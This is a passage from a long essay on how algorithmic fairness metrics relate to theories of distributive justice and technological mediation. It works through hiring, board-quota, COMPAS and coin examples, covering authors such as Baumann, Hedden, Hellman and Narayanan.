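4. *Pattern.* How should the benefit be spread between the groups?

With two possible decisions and two possible outcomes, the choice of benefit comes down to four numbers. If the pattern is equality, the resulting metric requires that

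average benefit (Group A, people with equal claims) = average benefit (Group B, people with equal claims)

For the second choice, Baumann and colleagues recommend comparing only groups whose membership is a plausible direct or indirect cause of inequality, such as men and women in a sexist society. Otherwise a decision maker could pick groupings that make its system look good.

Suppose that in the hiring example a qualified person who gets the job gains 1. An unqualified person who gets it loses 0.5, perhaps because they will soon be dismissed. Anyone rejected neither gains nor loses.

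| People with an equal claim | Average benefit, Group A | Average benefit, Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | (40 − 5) / 100 = 0.35 | (16 − 2) / 100 = 0.14 |
| Qualified applicants | 40 / 50 = 0.8 | 16 / 20 = 0.8 |
| Unqualified applicants | −5 / 50 = −0.1 | −2 / 80 = −0.025 |
| People hired | (40 − 5) / 50 = 0.7 | (16 − 2) / 20 = 0.7 |

If all applicants have an equal claim, the employer has treated Group B much worse. If only qualified applicants or only the people hired have an equal claim, it has treated the groups equally. Two critics could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether the hiring was fair, because they disagree about who has an equal claim.

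The row for unqualified applicants shows that it also matters what counts as a benefit. The earlier violation of equalised odds favoured Group A, but if being hired for a job one cannot do is a harm, the same difference disadvantages Group A.

Working backwards, Baumann and colleagues show which choices would produce each of the standard metrics. For hiring, their results look like this.

| Metric | What counts as the benefit | Who has an equal claim |
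|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Getting the job, whether or not one is qualified | All applicants |
| Equal opportunity | Getting the job | Qualified applicants |
| Equalised odds | Getting the job | Qualified applicants among themselves, and unqualified applicants among themselves |
| Predictive parity | Being qualified for the job one got | People hired |

All four use equality as the pattern. The size of the benefit often makes no difference. Among the people hired, for instance, the average benefit in the example is 1.5 × PPV − 0.5, so groups with equal predictive values also have equal average benefits. The size does matter over all applicants, because demographic parity requires that a job be worth the same to qualified and unqualified people. Comparing 0.35 with 0.14 is therefore a new metric rather than a version of demographic parity.

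Baumann and colleagues use this reading to show what a bank assumes if it adopts equal opportunity for men and women. It assumes that a loan is worth the same to everyone who would repay it, that only those people have a claim, and that the bank may ignore what happens to people who default. It also assumes that equality is worth having even if both groups end up worse off. A critic could reasonably dispute any of these assumptions.

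### Equality and its alternatives

The last assumption is a problem in the hiring example. Suppose all applicants have an equal claim. Group B contains only 20 qualified people, so its average benefit cannot exceed 0.20 even if the employer selects perfectly. Group A's average is 0.35, so the employer can equalise the groups only by making Group A worse off. Philosophers call this problem the levelling-down objection to equality.

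Baumann and colleagues consider three other patterns. *Maximin*, which they associate with the philosopher John Rawls, means making the worst-off group as well off as possible. *Priority* means maximising total benefit, with extra weight on the worst-off group's benefit. *Sufficiency* means bringing every group up to some minimum. To see how they differ, suppose the employer has a third option, which is to move some interviewing time from Group A to Group B. It then hires 36 qualified and 12 unqualified people from A, and 18 qualified and 2 unqualified people from B.

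| Option | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the current hires | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Hire only 20 people from Group A, 16 of them qualified | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Move interviewing time to Group B | 0.30 | 0.17 |

Equality favours the second option, although 24 qualified people in Group A lose their jobs and nobody in Group B gains. Maximin favours the third. Under priority, the answer depends on how much weight Group B's benefit gets. If it counts double, the third option scores 0.64 and the current hires 0.63, but if it counts one and a half times, the current hires score slightly higher. Under sufficiency, a minimum of 0.15 would allow only the third option, while a minimum of 0.10 would allow all three. Naming a pattern is therefore not always enough, because priority and sufficiency each also need a number that someone has to defend.

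Baumann and colleagues give a medical example in which demographic parity would harm the patients it was supposed to help. A new drug cures cancer but causes severe side effects in some patients, more often in a minority group. They count a cure without side effects as 0, a year of untreated cancer as −0.4 and a year of side effects as −0.8. A patient with probability p of avoiding side effects can expect −0.8 × (1 − p) from treatment, which is better than −0.4 only if p is above 0.5. The hospital already treats everyone above that level. Demographic parity requires equal treatment rates, so the hospital would have to treat minority patients below that level or turn away majority patients whom the drug would help. Treating a minority patient with p = 0.3 would lower their expected outcome from −0.4 to −0.56.

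Choices that look sensible one at a time can also combine badly. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) derived the decision rules that give the decision maker the best results at each level of fairness. Under demographic parity, these rules always favour the people most likely to succeed. But if failure counts as a harm to the person, the best rule under equality may favour people who are less likely to succeed. In one simulated example, success benefits both sides by 1, while failure harms the person by 1 and the decision maker by 0.5. Rejecting someone with a 90% chance of success lowers the group's total benefit by 0.8 and the decision maker's by 0.85. Rejecting someone with a 60% chance lowers them by 0.2 and 0.4, so the decision maker loses nearly twice as much for each unit of benefit the group loses. A decision maker that has to lower the better-off group's average therefore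 loses least by rejecting that group's strongest candidates. Maximin would give it no reason to do so, because rejecting them does not help the worse-off group.

The four choices also leave out what the decision maker wants for itself. In *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*, Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2023) add the questions of how to measure the decision maker's benefit and how much of it to give up for fairness. They tested this on German credit data, with maximin as the pattern and people who would repay as the ones with a claim. The fairest rule gave a loan to everyone who could repay it, but most of the efficient compromises between fairness and profit would have lost the bank money. Their web tool, FairnessLab, displays such compromises, but they acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing among them.

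### Metrics and theories of equal opportunity

Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML*, had already connected metrics to philosophical theories of equal opportunity. They define a person's advantage as the difference between what the person gets from a decision and what the person ought to get, based only on things for which it is fair to hold them accountable. On a view they take from Rawls, people who ought to get the same should have the same prospects of advantage, whatever their race, sex or family background.

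| Metric | What a person ought to get depends on | What a person gets | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Nothing, as it is the same for everyone | The decision | Rawlsian |
| Equalised odds | Whether they are qualified | The decision | Rawlsian |
| Equal accuracy | Nothing, as it is the same for everyone | A correct decision or an error | Rawlsian |
| Predictive parity, for both hires and rejections | What the system predicts about them | Whether they are in fact qualified | Luck egalitarian |

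The same Rawlsian principle leads to equalised odds if one holds applicants accountable for their qualifications, and to demographic parity if one thinks that family and schooling determine qualifications and that nobody is accountable for those. Equal accuracy fits the principle formally, but Heidari and colleagues point out that it does not distinguish errors that help a person from errors that hurt them. The employer in the example misjudged 20% of Group A and 8% of Group B. In each group, half of the errors were rejections of qualified people and half were hires of unqualified people.

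Predictive parity needs a different theory because, under this metric, what people deserve depends on the system's own predictions. Luck egalitarians want to remove the effects of luck, and one version of their view does this by comparing people by their rank within their own group. Heidari and colleagues give the example of Alice and Anna in one group, with five and three years of education, and Ben and Bob in another, with seven and five. On the Rawlsian view, Alice should have the same prospects as Bob because both have five years of education, while on the luck egalitarian view she should have the same prospects as Ben because each ranks first in their own group.

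Getting from there to predictive parity requires assuming that the prediction reflects what a person deserves and that the true outcome is what they get. These assumptions sometimes make sense. The law punishes drunk drivers according to the risk they take, although only a few of them crash. Heidari and colleagues also imagine an online course that uses students' study habits to predict whether they are ready for a difficult exam. Students are responsible for how they study, and the exam result is what they gain or lose.

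Neither assumption fits hiring well, since an employer hands out jobs, not qualifications. Baumann and colleagues' reading of predictive parity is just as awkward, because it makes an applicant's claim depend on the employer having already hired her. This is probably because predictive parity mainly serves whoever relies on the prediction, such as an employer or a judge. Their interest in it is legitimate, but it isn't a claim that applicants or defendants would make for themselves.

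### How closely metrics and principles fit

Leben (2020), in *Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning*, gives a rival account of which principles go with which metrics. He links both predictive parity and demographic parity to the view that designers are responsible for the classifications they intend, while unequal errors are side effects. In his account, equal error rates suit people who care most about those the system harms, and equal opportunity suits people who think rewards should match what people deserve. Predictive parity thus has at least two philosophical defences, one from Heidari and colleagues and one from Leben, which have little in common.

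Both accounts can be right, because a proof that certain moral assumptions lead to a metric does not rule out other assumptions that lead to the same metric. A critic who infers a moral claim from a bank's metric has found a possible justification, but still has to ask the bank for its actual one. This is a reason to state the goal in words as well as give the formula.

A single principle can also lead to several metrics, even when everyone agrees on the facts. Leben describes a libertarian principle under which a system need not reduce existing inequalities but must not enlarge them, much like Yeom and Tschantz's goal of avoiding disparity amplification. In his invented data for a parole system, 48% of white prisoners and 70% of black prisoners reoffend. Among those who do not reoffend, the system labels 10% of white prisoners and 17% of black prisoners high risk. Subtracting the rates gives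 a false positive gap of 7 percentage points, well below the 22-point gap in reoffending, so the system passes the test. Dividing them gives a black false positive rate 1.7 times the white one, while the reoffending rate is only about 1.4 times as high, so the system fails. Leben's description of the test suggests subtracting, but his formula amounts to dividing, and the principle does not determine which is right.

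Group metrics capture other principles only in part. In *Complex Equality and Algorithmic Fairness*, Wielinga draws on the philosopher Michael Walzer's argument that each kind of social good has its own proper basis for distribution. Wielinga considers a system that flags recipients of unemployment benefit for fraud checks. Benefits should go to people who need them, and withholding them wrongly is a serious harm. Equal rates of wrongful flags across groups therefore seem the best available metric, but only as an approximation, because distributing benefits by need also requires few wrongful flags in total. A system that wrongly flagged 40% of honest recipients in every group would still satisfy the metric.

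In *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024) turn this into a general criticism that also applies to their own earlier work on the four choices. Most theories of distributive justice concern what each individual should get, whereas group metrics compare averages. Since real systems never give everyone what they should get, Hertweck and colleagues argue that a group metric tests only whether the departures from this ideal fall more heavily on some groups.

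Two of their examples show why both tests are necessary. In the first, a whole class deserves a B, but the teacher gives a C to every student from one small group. Few grades are wrong, but all the errors fall on one group. In the second, a bank decides on loans by tossing a coin. The groups do equally well, but half of the people who would have repaid are refused. In the hiring example, an employer that took only 5 of Group A's 50 qualified applicants and 2 of Group B's 20 would satisfy equal opportunity while rejecting 90% of the qualified applicants. A decision maker who believes that qualified people deserve jobs therefore needs to measure both how many of them get jobs and how evenly the failures are spread across groups. If the two measures conflict, choosing between them is another moral decision.

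### Values that are not distributions

All of these methods assume that fairness is about who ends up with how much, but some theories of justice deny this. Baumann and colleagues concede that their framework cannot accommodate Robert Nozick's entitlement theory, which says that a distribution is just if people acquired what they have by just means, whatever pattern results. A formula that uses only the final distribution lacks the information to test how people acquired what they have.

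Group metrics also don't measure due process or respect. Two employers could both have the hiring results in the example, but one tells rejected applicants why it turned them down and corrects its mistakes when they point them out, while the other never replies. Every group metric would give both employers the same score. Jacobs notes that people who hear that a system is "fair" may expect justice or dignity from it, and will not necessarily get either. Wielinga also asks who should be distributing a good in the first place. For example, a government system that assigned citizens their romantic partners would be objectionable even if it did so evenly.

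A defender of the four-choice framework could reply that a fair hearing is itself a benefit, so a metric can include it. Hertweck and colleagues allow for benefits such as autonomy and freedom, if the people involved can agree on how to measure them. If employers recorded which applicants received reasons, comparing the groups would expose an employer that explained its decisions only to Group A. Under equality, however, an employer that gave reasons to nobody would do as well as one that gave them to everybody. Sufficiency comes closer because it sets a minimum, but Baumann and colleagues apply that minimum to each group's average, so a group could meet it even if one applicant in ten had no hearing. Requiring a hearing for every applicant and counting the failures would be a useful check on the employer, but someone would first have to define a proper hearing in words.

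## Metrics as mediators of moral reasoning

A decision maker gets from a moral principle to a formula by choosing who benefits, who has a claim and how to share things out. Schwöbel and Remmers think that working on the formula can also improve people's thinking about the goal. They call their framework "a technically mediated way" of presenting fairness issues, and refer readers to the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek. According to his theory of technological mediation, technologies help shape what people perceive, how they act and which moral questions they see.

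### How technologies shape perception and action

Verbeek builds on the philosopher Don Ihde, who distinguished four relations between people, technologies and the world. *The Technological Mediation of Morality* (2021) explains these relations with everyday examples.

| Relation | What the person does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | Perceives or acts through the device, hardly noticing it | Glasses, a blind person's cane |
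| Hermeneutic | Reads a representation of the world and interprets it | A thermometer, an MRI scan |
| Alterity | Deals with the device itself | A cash machine, a robot |
| Background | Lives with the device as part of the surroundings | Lighting, heating |

"Hermeneutic" means relating to interpretation. A thermometer gives a number without making anyone feel warm or cold, and that number is informative only to people who know how to read it.

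In *Materializing Morality*, Verbeek (2006) adopts Ihde's idea that the devices people use to perceive the world amplify some aspects of reality and reduce others. An infrared camera loses most of what the naked eye sees in a tree, but it shows whether the tree is healthy. Technologies also affect action. A speed bump makes drivers slow down because it could damage their cars, whatever they think of the speed limit. Designers only partly control these effects because people often find new uses for a device. The telephone and the typewriter, for example, began as aids for people who were hard of hearing or blind.

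Verbeek's main example is obstetric ultrasound. A scan shows the fetus as something separate from its mother, and lets a doctor measure the fold at the back of its neck to estimate the risk of Down's syndrome. Parents may then see the fetus as a possible patient. Where abortion is available, they also have to decide whether to continue the pregnancy, and even declining the scan becomes a decision. Ultrasound can therefore change how people think about abortion, although it wasn't developed for that purpose.

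A fairness metric fits the hermeneutic relation best. An auditor who compares false positive rates reads two percentages, such as the 45% and 23% from Broward County, and has to interpret them because she doesn't see the court treat anyone unfairly. Metrics also amplify some aspects of a situation and reduce others. The false positive rate draws attention to defendants who were not arrested again, while the predictive value draws attention to those labeled higher risk, and both leave out how the police decided whom to arrest.

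People's relation to a metric can change with use. If a company's software blocks the release of any system with a fairness gap of more than five points, the metric works more like a speed bump, directly constraining what people do. Once everyone relies on that check and nobody looks at it, the metric has become part of the background.

Selinger's *Confronting the Moral Dimensions of Technology Through Mediation Theory* (2012) introduces a debate about Verbeek's book *Moralizing Technology*. In the book, Verbeek argues that moral agency belongs to people and technologies in combination. Martin Peterson objects that Verbeek's criteria would also apply to mountains, because the Matterhorn shapes climbers' experiences much as a microscope shapes a scientist's. Ibo van de Poel adds that laws and social structures influence behaviour without being moral agents. Verbeek replies that his central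 claim is only that technologies help shape people's intentions, and that recognising this influence lets people take responsibility for it.

The more modest claim is enough for metrics, and it leaves the decision maker responsible for choosing a metric. But Peterson's objection is a useful warning. If almost anything can shape experience, saying that a metric does so means little until someone shows what would have gone differently without it.

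### Three claims about metrics

The statement that metrics mediate between technical and ethical debate could mean at least three things. The weakest claim is that a metric gives ethicists and engineers a shared reference. If an ethicist complains that a hiring system is unfair to qualified women, and an engineer reports that its true positive rates are equal, they can at least check whether they are talking about the same people. A clear definition in words might do this equally well.

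A stronger claim is that metrics shape which facts appear morally relevant. This claim is the closest parallel to ultrasound, and it could be true whether the influence is good or bad. An employer that monitors equal opportunity will notice when it rejects qualified applicants from one group, but it may pay less attention to why that group has fewer qualified applicants.

Schwöbel and Remmers need a third claim, that formal work can give people good reason to revise a goal, and they offer one detailed example in support. Evidence for this claim would have to show how a goal changed after the work and give some reason to think that the formal part caused the change.

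### Women on company boards

Several European countries require the boards of listed companies to include a minimum share of women, typically 30% to 40%. Norway introduced a 40% minimum as early as 2006. People make these appointments, but Schwöbel and Remmers count them as algorithmic in the broad sense that those people follow a set of rules. They take three goals from a 2013 report for the European Commission:

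1. Improve the ability of the disadvantaged group to compete for the available opportunities.
2. Limit the harm to women's careers from the unequal division of family responsibilities.
3. Ensure balanced representation of men and women in bodies with significant power.

The third goal reflects society's point of view. Its supporters might argue that powerful institutions should resemble the people they affect, or that diverse teams get better results.

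"Balanced representation" translates easily into demographic parity. If women are half the population, they should hold half the seats. But quota laws usually give companies several years to comply, whereas researchers normally apply demographic parity to a single round of decisions. Schwöbel and Remmers conclude that parity often works better as a long-term target. People can also agree on a target while disagreeing about how to reach it. In a 2010 survey, 77% of Europeans wanted more women in management, but only 19% favoured quotas imposed by law.

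Schwöbel and Remmers then consider what would happen if companies had to reach parity immediately. If few women met the current criteria, a company might have to appoint less qualified women over better qualified men. Colleagues might then doubt the women's competence, or even conclude that women in general were worse at the job. But more women on boards would provide role models and might encourage others to compete. Schwöbel and Remmers also doubt that qualified women are scarce, since 46% of women aged 30 to 34 in the EU had completed higher education in 2019, compared with 35% of men. However, companies look for more than a degree in a director, so these figures do not establish how many women would meet the criteria.

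A different problem leads Schwöbel and Remmers back to the goal itself. Suppose companies apply the quota to every appointment but the pool of qualified candidates never changes. Boards would be balanced only while the quota lasted. Schwöbel and Remmers do not regard this as success, because they want parity to be the process's "stationary distribution", the state it settles into without further intervention. That would require more women to qualify for board seats, possibly because companies had changed what counts as a qualification.

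They therefore return to the first goal, improving women's ability to compete, because it more fully describes what they want. Their revised target is "robust" parity, which would continue after the quota ended. They then consider other policies, such as company childcare, flexible hours, earlier investment in women's careers and a rule that employers nominate one man and one woman for each post. Of these, measures to help mothers return to work appear least effective. Part-time and flexible work, for example, may reinforce the expectation that women do more at home.

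### What the formal work added

Schwöbel and Remmers say that here the formal debate "has, in a way, informed the ethical one". But they ran no computation for this example, and most of the reasoning would work without a formula. The UN women's convention, which they quote, already said that special measures should end once equality of opportunity and treatment had been achieved, and improving women's ability to compete was the first goal on the Commission's list. A reader of both documents could have reached the same conclusion without knowing about demographic parity.

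The formula did help to expose an ambiguity. A board can be "balanced" because of a quota or because as many women as men qualify, and a model has to distinguish the two. Let s be the share of women on boards, q their share of qualified candidates and r the fraction of seats that become vacant each year. If companies without a quota appoint men and women in proportion to the candidates, then

next year's s = (1 − r) × s + r × q

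Suppose a quota has brought boards to 40% women, the share of women among qualified candidates (q) is only 20%, and a fifth of the seats become vacant each year. If the quota ends, the share of women on boards falls to 36% after one year and about 27% after five, and keeps falling towards 20%. Only a change in q can alter the level at which it settles. If the quota itself closed a twentieth of the gap between q and 40% each year, for instance by creating role models, q would reach 28% after ten years and about 33% after twenty. A government with estimates of these quantities could work out how long to keep the quota. A calculation like this would have better demonstrated what formal work can contribute.

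Even then, it would not have shown that the goal needed revising. A permanent quota achieves balanced representation, and someone who values that balance for democratic reasons might be content to keep the quota forever. It counts as a failure only for people who mainly want to improve women's ability to compete. Schwöbel and Remmers found that one of two goals could be met without the other, then chose between them on ethical grounds. They also assume that men and women with equal freedom would choose similar careers, an assumption they call somewhat controversial. If it is false, boards might not settle at parity even if women were fully able to compete.

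Verbeek's theory cannot fill the gap. Schwöbel and Remmers cite him only in a footnote, and his account of ultrasound gives a reason to expect a technology to influence moral thinking, for better or worse, but no general reason to expect it to improve that thinking.

### Hedden's coins

Philosophers' response to the incompatibility theorems is a better test, because the formal result came first. Calibration and equal error rates usually conflict when base rates differ, and many people concluded that some unfairness was inevitable. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, concludes instead that most of the metrics are not requirements of fairness.

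Hedden imagines giving each person, at random, a biased coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads. He then splits the people at random between two rooms, and an algorithm has to predict whose coins will land heads. It uses the number on the label as the person's score, and predicts heads if the number is above 0.5. No other method could be expected to do as well, and this one ignores which room a person is in. Hedden considers it perfectly fair.

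Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. The results below assume the coins land exactly in the labelled proportions.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads (base rate) | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Heads predictions, among everyone | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Heads predictions, among those who got heads | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
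| Heads predictions, among those who got tails | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Heads, among those with a heads prediction | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |
| Wrong predictions | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

Hedden examines eleven fairness metrics, and ten of them fail, including demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalised odds and predictive parity. The exception is calibration within groups. For example, 75% of the people with a score of 0.75 got heads, as did 40% of those with a score of 0.4.

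The same method makes more mistakes in Room B because Room B has only close calls, while Room A has mostly clear cases. Unequal base rates cannot explain the difference, because half the people in each room got heads. Hedden argues that a requirement of fairness is something every fair algorithm satisfies. Since this algorithm is fair and fails ten of the metrics, he concludes that those ten are not requirements.

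Hedden argues only briefly for calibration itself. If a score of 0.7 meant a 70% chance of the outcome in one group and a 50% chance in another, the same score would be different evidence depending on a person's group, and he thinks this would amount to treating people differently because of their group. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) adds a practical reason, which is that such scores give a decision maker who cares about the outcome and can see each person's group an incentive to treat the groups differently.

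The coin example is only weak evidence for calibration, even though calibration survives it, because the labels are true probabilities by stipulation and an algorithm that copies them is bound to be calibrated. Hedden also considers a version with unlabelled coins, where everyone knows that each coin in Room A has a 0.1 chance of heads and each coin in Room B a 0.3 chance. Calibrated scores would then have to depend on the room. Hedden says that if fairness cannot require both calibration and ignoring group membership, he would give up the requirement to ignore group membership.

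### Hellman's case for error rates

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman had defended a version of ProPublica's measure a year earlier. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), she imagines a medical test given to 100 Greens and 100 Blues.

| | Greens | Blues |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, positive result | 60 | 16 |
| Healthy, positive result | 20 | 5 |
| Sick, negative result | 6 | 22 |
| Healthy, negative result | 14 | 57 |

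A positive result is correct about 75% of the time for both Greens and Blues, so predictive parity roughly holds. But the test detects 91% of sick Greens and only 42% of sick Blues, and it gives false positives to 59% of healthy Greens and 8% of healthy Blues. She then uses the same numbers for an invented parole system, with "high risk" in place of a positive result.

Hellman argues that predictive parity concerns what to believe, whereas fairness usually concerns what to do. In one of her examples, a family finds a bat in the house with their baby. The doctor thinks it very unlikely that the baby has rabies but recommends treatment anyway, because untreated rabies is fatal. In another, a juror is 75% sure that John punched Bill. She should find John liable in a civil case and acquit him in a criminal one, because convicting an innocent person is a much worse mistake than wrongly making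 him pay damages. In both examples, the right action depends on how bad each kind of error would be as well as on the evidence.

Hellman's next example is an exam that measures women's knowledge more accurately than men's. We can't tell whether it is unfair to men without knowing whether the errors raise or lower their grades. A well-prepared man might complain that his grade doesn't distinguish him from weaker students, but a well-prepared woman with the same grade has the same complaint. Hellman concludes that this is an objection to using an inaccurate exam, rather than to treating men worse than women.

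Hellman therefore looks at the balance between the two kinds of error. In the parole version, the Greens have 20 wrongful high-risk labels for every 6 missed reoffenders, while the Blues have 5 for every 22, so the system seems to treat wrongly detaining a Green as less serious than wrongly detaining a Blue. She says that such a difference suggests unfairness without proving it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* explains that the balance of errors also depends on base rates. Hedden's coin example shows that the balance can differ between groups even when base rates are equal. Room A has three false positives and one false negative, and Room B has four of each, although the algorithm uses the same threshold for both.

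The two positions are closer than they first appear. Hedden accepts that failing one of his ten metrics can be evidence of unfairness, which is all that Hellman claims for hers. Both would sometimes let a system use group membership. Hellman suggests that unstable housing might predict reoffending better for white defendants than for black ones, so a system that used a defendant's race could make fewer mistakes. They disagree mainly about calibration, which Hedden thinks fairness may require and Hellman regards as mostly a matter of belief.

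### Replies to Hedden

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) argue in *People are not coins* that Hedden's coin example is too unlike ordinary prediction. Researchers can estimate a coin's bias by tossing it many times, but they cannot rerun a 50-year-old's next ten years to see how often she dies of cancer. Instead, they follow perhaps 1,000 people her age and apply the overall rate to her. According to Viganò and colleagues, people have some claim to be treated as individuals, and judging them from other people's data may violate it. Such predictions may therefore have to meet extra conditions to be fair, possibly including equal error rates. They compare Hedden's argument to finding a healthy red whale of one kind and concluding that no kind of whale has to be blue to be healthy.

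Hedden partly anticipated this in a second version of his example, where an algorithm predicts something like loan defaults from people's features, and the people are then randomly assigned to two rooms. The predictions could easily come from other people's data, and the error rates could still differ between the rooms without the algorithm being unfair to anyone because of their room. *People are not coins* therefore needs to explain why using other people's data would make unequal error rates between these two rooms unfair.

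The example is more vulnerable in its use of rooms as groups. Hedden acknowledges that room assignment, unlike race or sex, has no history of oppression and does not affect how people behave. He replies that a single counterexample is enough to show that fairness does not require a particular metric. That is true if the claim is that fairness requires equal error rates between any two groups. But a critic could claim that fairness requires them only between groups with a history of injustice, and the coin example would not refute that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lazar and Stone hold a similar view. They think a system is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and could be improved without unreasonably burdening everyone else. The example does not refute this view either, because nobody in Room B is disadvantaged in the relevant sense.

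Other philosophers have challenged calibration itself. Hu's *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) rejects the popular idea that calibration makes a score "mean the same thing" for everyone. In the hiring example, the 50 people hired from Group A all had a score of 0.8, and 40 of them were qualified. Suppose 25 of the 50 had changed careers, and 17 of those were qualified, compared with 23 of the other 25. The same score would then mean a 68% chance of being qualified for the career changers and 92% for the others. People belong to many groups at once, and only a perfectly accurate system could be calibrated for every group.

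Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, points out that people do not usually regard a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring as unfair bias, and finds it hard to see why algorithms should be different. Loi and Heitz's *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) argues that violating calibration is unfair in some contexts and not in others, so no single example on either side can settle the matter. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) describes several more cases in which error rates differ without apparent unfairness, such as two sections of a class whose papers a teacher grades by identical criteria. These cases undermine a universal rule requiring equal error rates, but they do not show that unequal error rates are harmless in court.

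All such metrics may miss some moral differences. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) compares a system that predicts crime with one that uses cameras. Both send police to minority neighbourhoods more often and have unequal error rates, yet they provoke different moral reactions. If those reactions are sound, error rates cannot explain the moral difference between the two systems.

### What changed because of the theorems

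Unlike the company-board formula, the theorems revealed a conflict between ethical aims. Before the theorems appeared, someone could sincerely want risk scores to be equally informative about every group and also want innocent people in every group to face the same risk of a wrongful label. The wording of these aims doesn't show that they conflict. Once people knew about the conflict, they had to give up one aim, rank the two, or accept that every imperfect system would be unfair in some way.

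Philosophers have not agreed on which of these to do, but their debate has produced useful distinctions, such as between a metric that fairness requires and one whose failure is only a warning sign. It has also drawn attention to remedies outside the algorithm. Hedden compares a calibrated risk tool to a congestion charge that falls hardest on poor drivers. A city could keep the charge and cut those drivers' taxes, and a court could keep the tool but change what it does with the scores. The debate may also influence thinking beyond algorithms. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* asks in its subtitle whether views about fairness in algorithms should change views about fairness elsewhere.

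This is good evidence that formal results can change moral argument, though mostly argument about general principles. None of these philosophers was revising a goal for a particular court or bank, which is what Schwöbel and Remmers want decision makers to do.

The debate also shows that metrics affect which facts seem relevant, sometimes unhelpfully. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that COMPAS led many people to assume that some mathematical formula must be important to fairness. It quotes Green and Hu, who think that treating a conflict between statistics as proof that fairness is impossible means "mistaking the map for the territory". The entry also says that the field "has a hole at its very center" because its members seldom say what they think fairness requires. Sharing many formulas did not lead them to state their goals.

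### Imagined consensus and lost readers

In *Valuation Pipelines in AI*, on the Blog of the APA, Mouser argues that metrics can make moral debate worse. He studies how AI researchers turn ideas like fairness into numbers, and is struck by how little time they spend deciding which numbers to use. Much of their work relies on benchmarks, which combine a dataset, a metric and a challenge to beat the best score so far. A benchmark is more likely to catch on if its data are easy to obtain, its metric is simple to calculate and its results leave room for improvement. These features have little to do with whether the metric measures fairness well. Busy researchers then copy the most popular papers, so a metric can become standard largely by accident.

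Mouser calls such metrics "sites of imagined moral consensus". Everyone can see the numbers improving, so nobody asks whether they agreed on what the numbers should measure. By the time ethicists or regulators get involved, the choice of metric has determined what counts. In Ihde's terms, the metric has moved from something people interpret to something in the background.

His essay doesn't measure how often this happens, but it fits the reviews that found many papers on bias without a stated ethical concern. It also identifies a weakness in the idea of a shared reference. Two researchers who both report equal true positive rates may value them for different reasons, one as a way to reward merit and the other as a first step towards equal representation. They may discover this difference only when base rates change and their preferred policies diverge.

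A shared reference also has to be usable. Jacobs and Wallach complain that mathematical debate shuts out the people most affected by a system. Even specialists can get the terms wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry defines the false positive rate as the share of positive predictions that are wrong. ProPublica used the standard definition, which is the share of people not arrested again who had received a positive prediction. By the encyclopedia's definition, the rates in Broward County would be 37% for black defendants and 41% for white ones, and the disparity ProPublica reported would disappear. A judge or defendant who looked up the term there could misunderstand the dispute.

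Careful explanation helps readers without technical training. Hellman invented the Greens and Blues for them, and her tables let them check her claims with simple division. But even a well-explained metric can narrow people's view. *The Technological Mediation of Morality* summarises a related difficulty described by Verbeek and Olya Kudina: by the time people know what a technology does to society, it may already have changed the values they would use to judge it. After years of monitoring equal opportunity, an employer might sincerely believe that fairness means equal true positive rates, and revise its stated goal to match.

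To an observer, this would look much like the change of mind about company boards. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the reason for the revision would make sense to someone who has never seen the metric. "We want women to be able to compete without a quota" would make sense to that person, but "We now define fairness as equal true positive rates" would not until the employer explained why only qualified applicants have a claim.

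## The case that metrics are the wrong place to settle fairness

Mouser objected to badly chosen metrics, but Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, raises an objection that applies to well-chosen ones too. He wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning with Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt, and describes the experience as "a half-decade-long exercise in disillusionment". He now thinks we can learn little from an algorithm's statistics about whether people are treated justly.

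### Fairness as a property of institutions

Narayanan argues that fairness is a property of a whole decision-making institution, and that nobody can judge it without studying the organisation that uses the algorithm, the people it makes decisions about and the society around them. In his view, researchers make a category error when they treat the statistics of one component as a measure of how fairly the institution decides, because they give the component a property that only the institution can have.

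He cites Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky, where judges began using risk scores to set bail. White defendants benefited more than black defendants because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban counties did, not because the scores were more biased than the judges' own discretion. Within each county, releases rose by similar amounts for both groups. Someone who audited only the scores would have missed the cause.

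However, Stevenson's result itself compares how courts treated two groups, as a group metric does. The Kentucky case is therefore an argument against measuring only the algorithm, but metrics could still be used to measure the decisions of a whole court system.

Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe (2021), in *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness*, reach a similar conclusion from a review of 310 articles. They argue that technical and social arrangements together determine how fair decisions are. For example, some laws forbid organisations to collect data on sex or ethnicity, but engineers need those data to find and correct gaps between groups. Lawmakers and engineers can therefore hinder each other even when both want to prevent discrimination. Dolata and colleagues also warn against purely social remedies that ignore how the algorithms work.

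### If COMPAS had equal error rates

Narayanan asks whether it would be just to use COMPAS if ProPublica had found no racial gap. Suppose 34% of defendants with no new arrest were labeled higher-risk in both groups, instead of 45% in one and 23% in the other. A court might still detain about a third of the people who would not have been arrested again.

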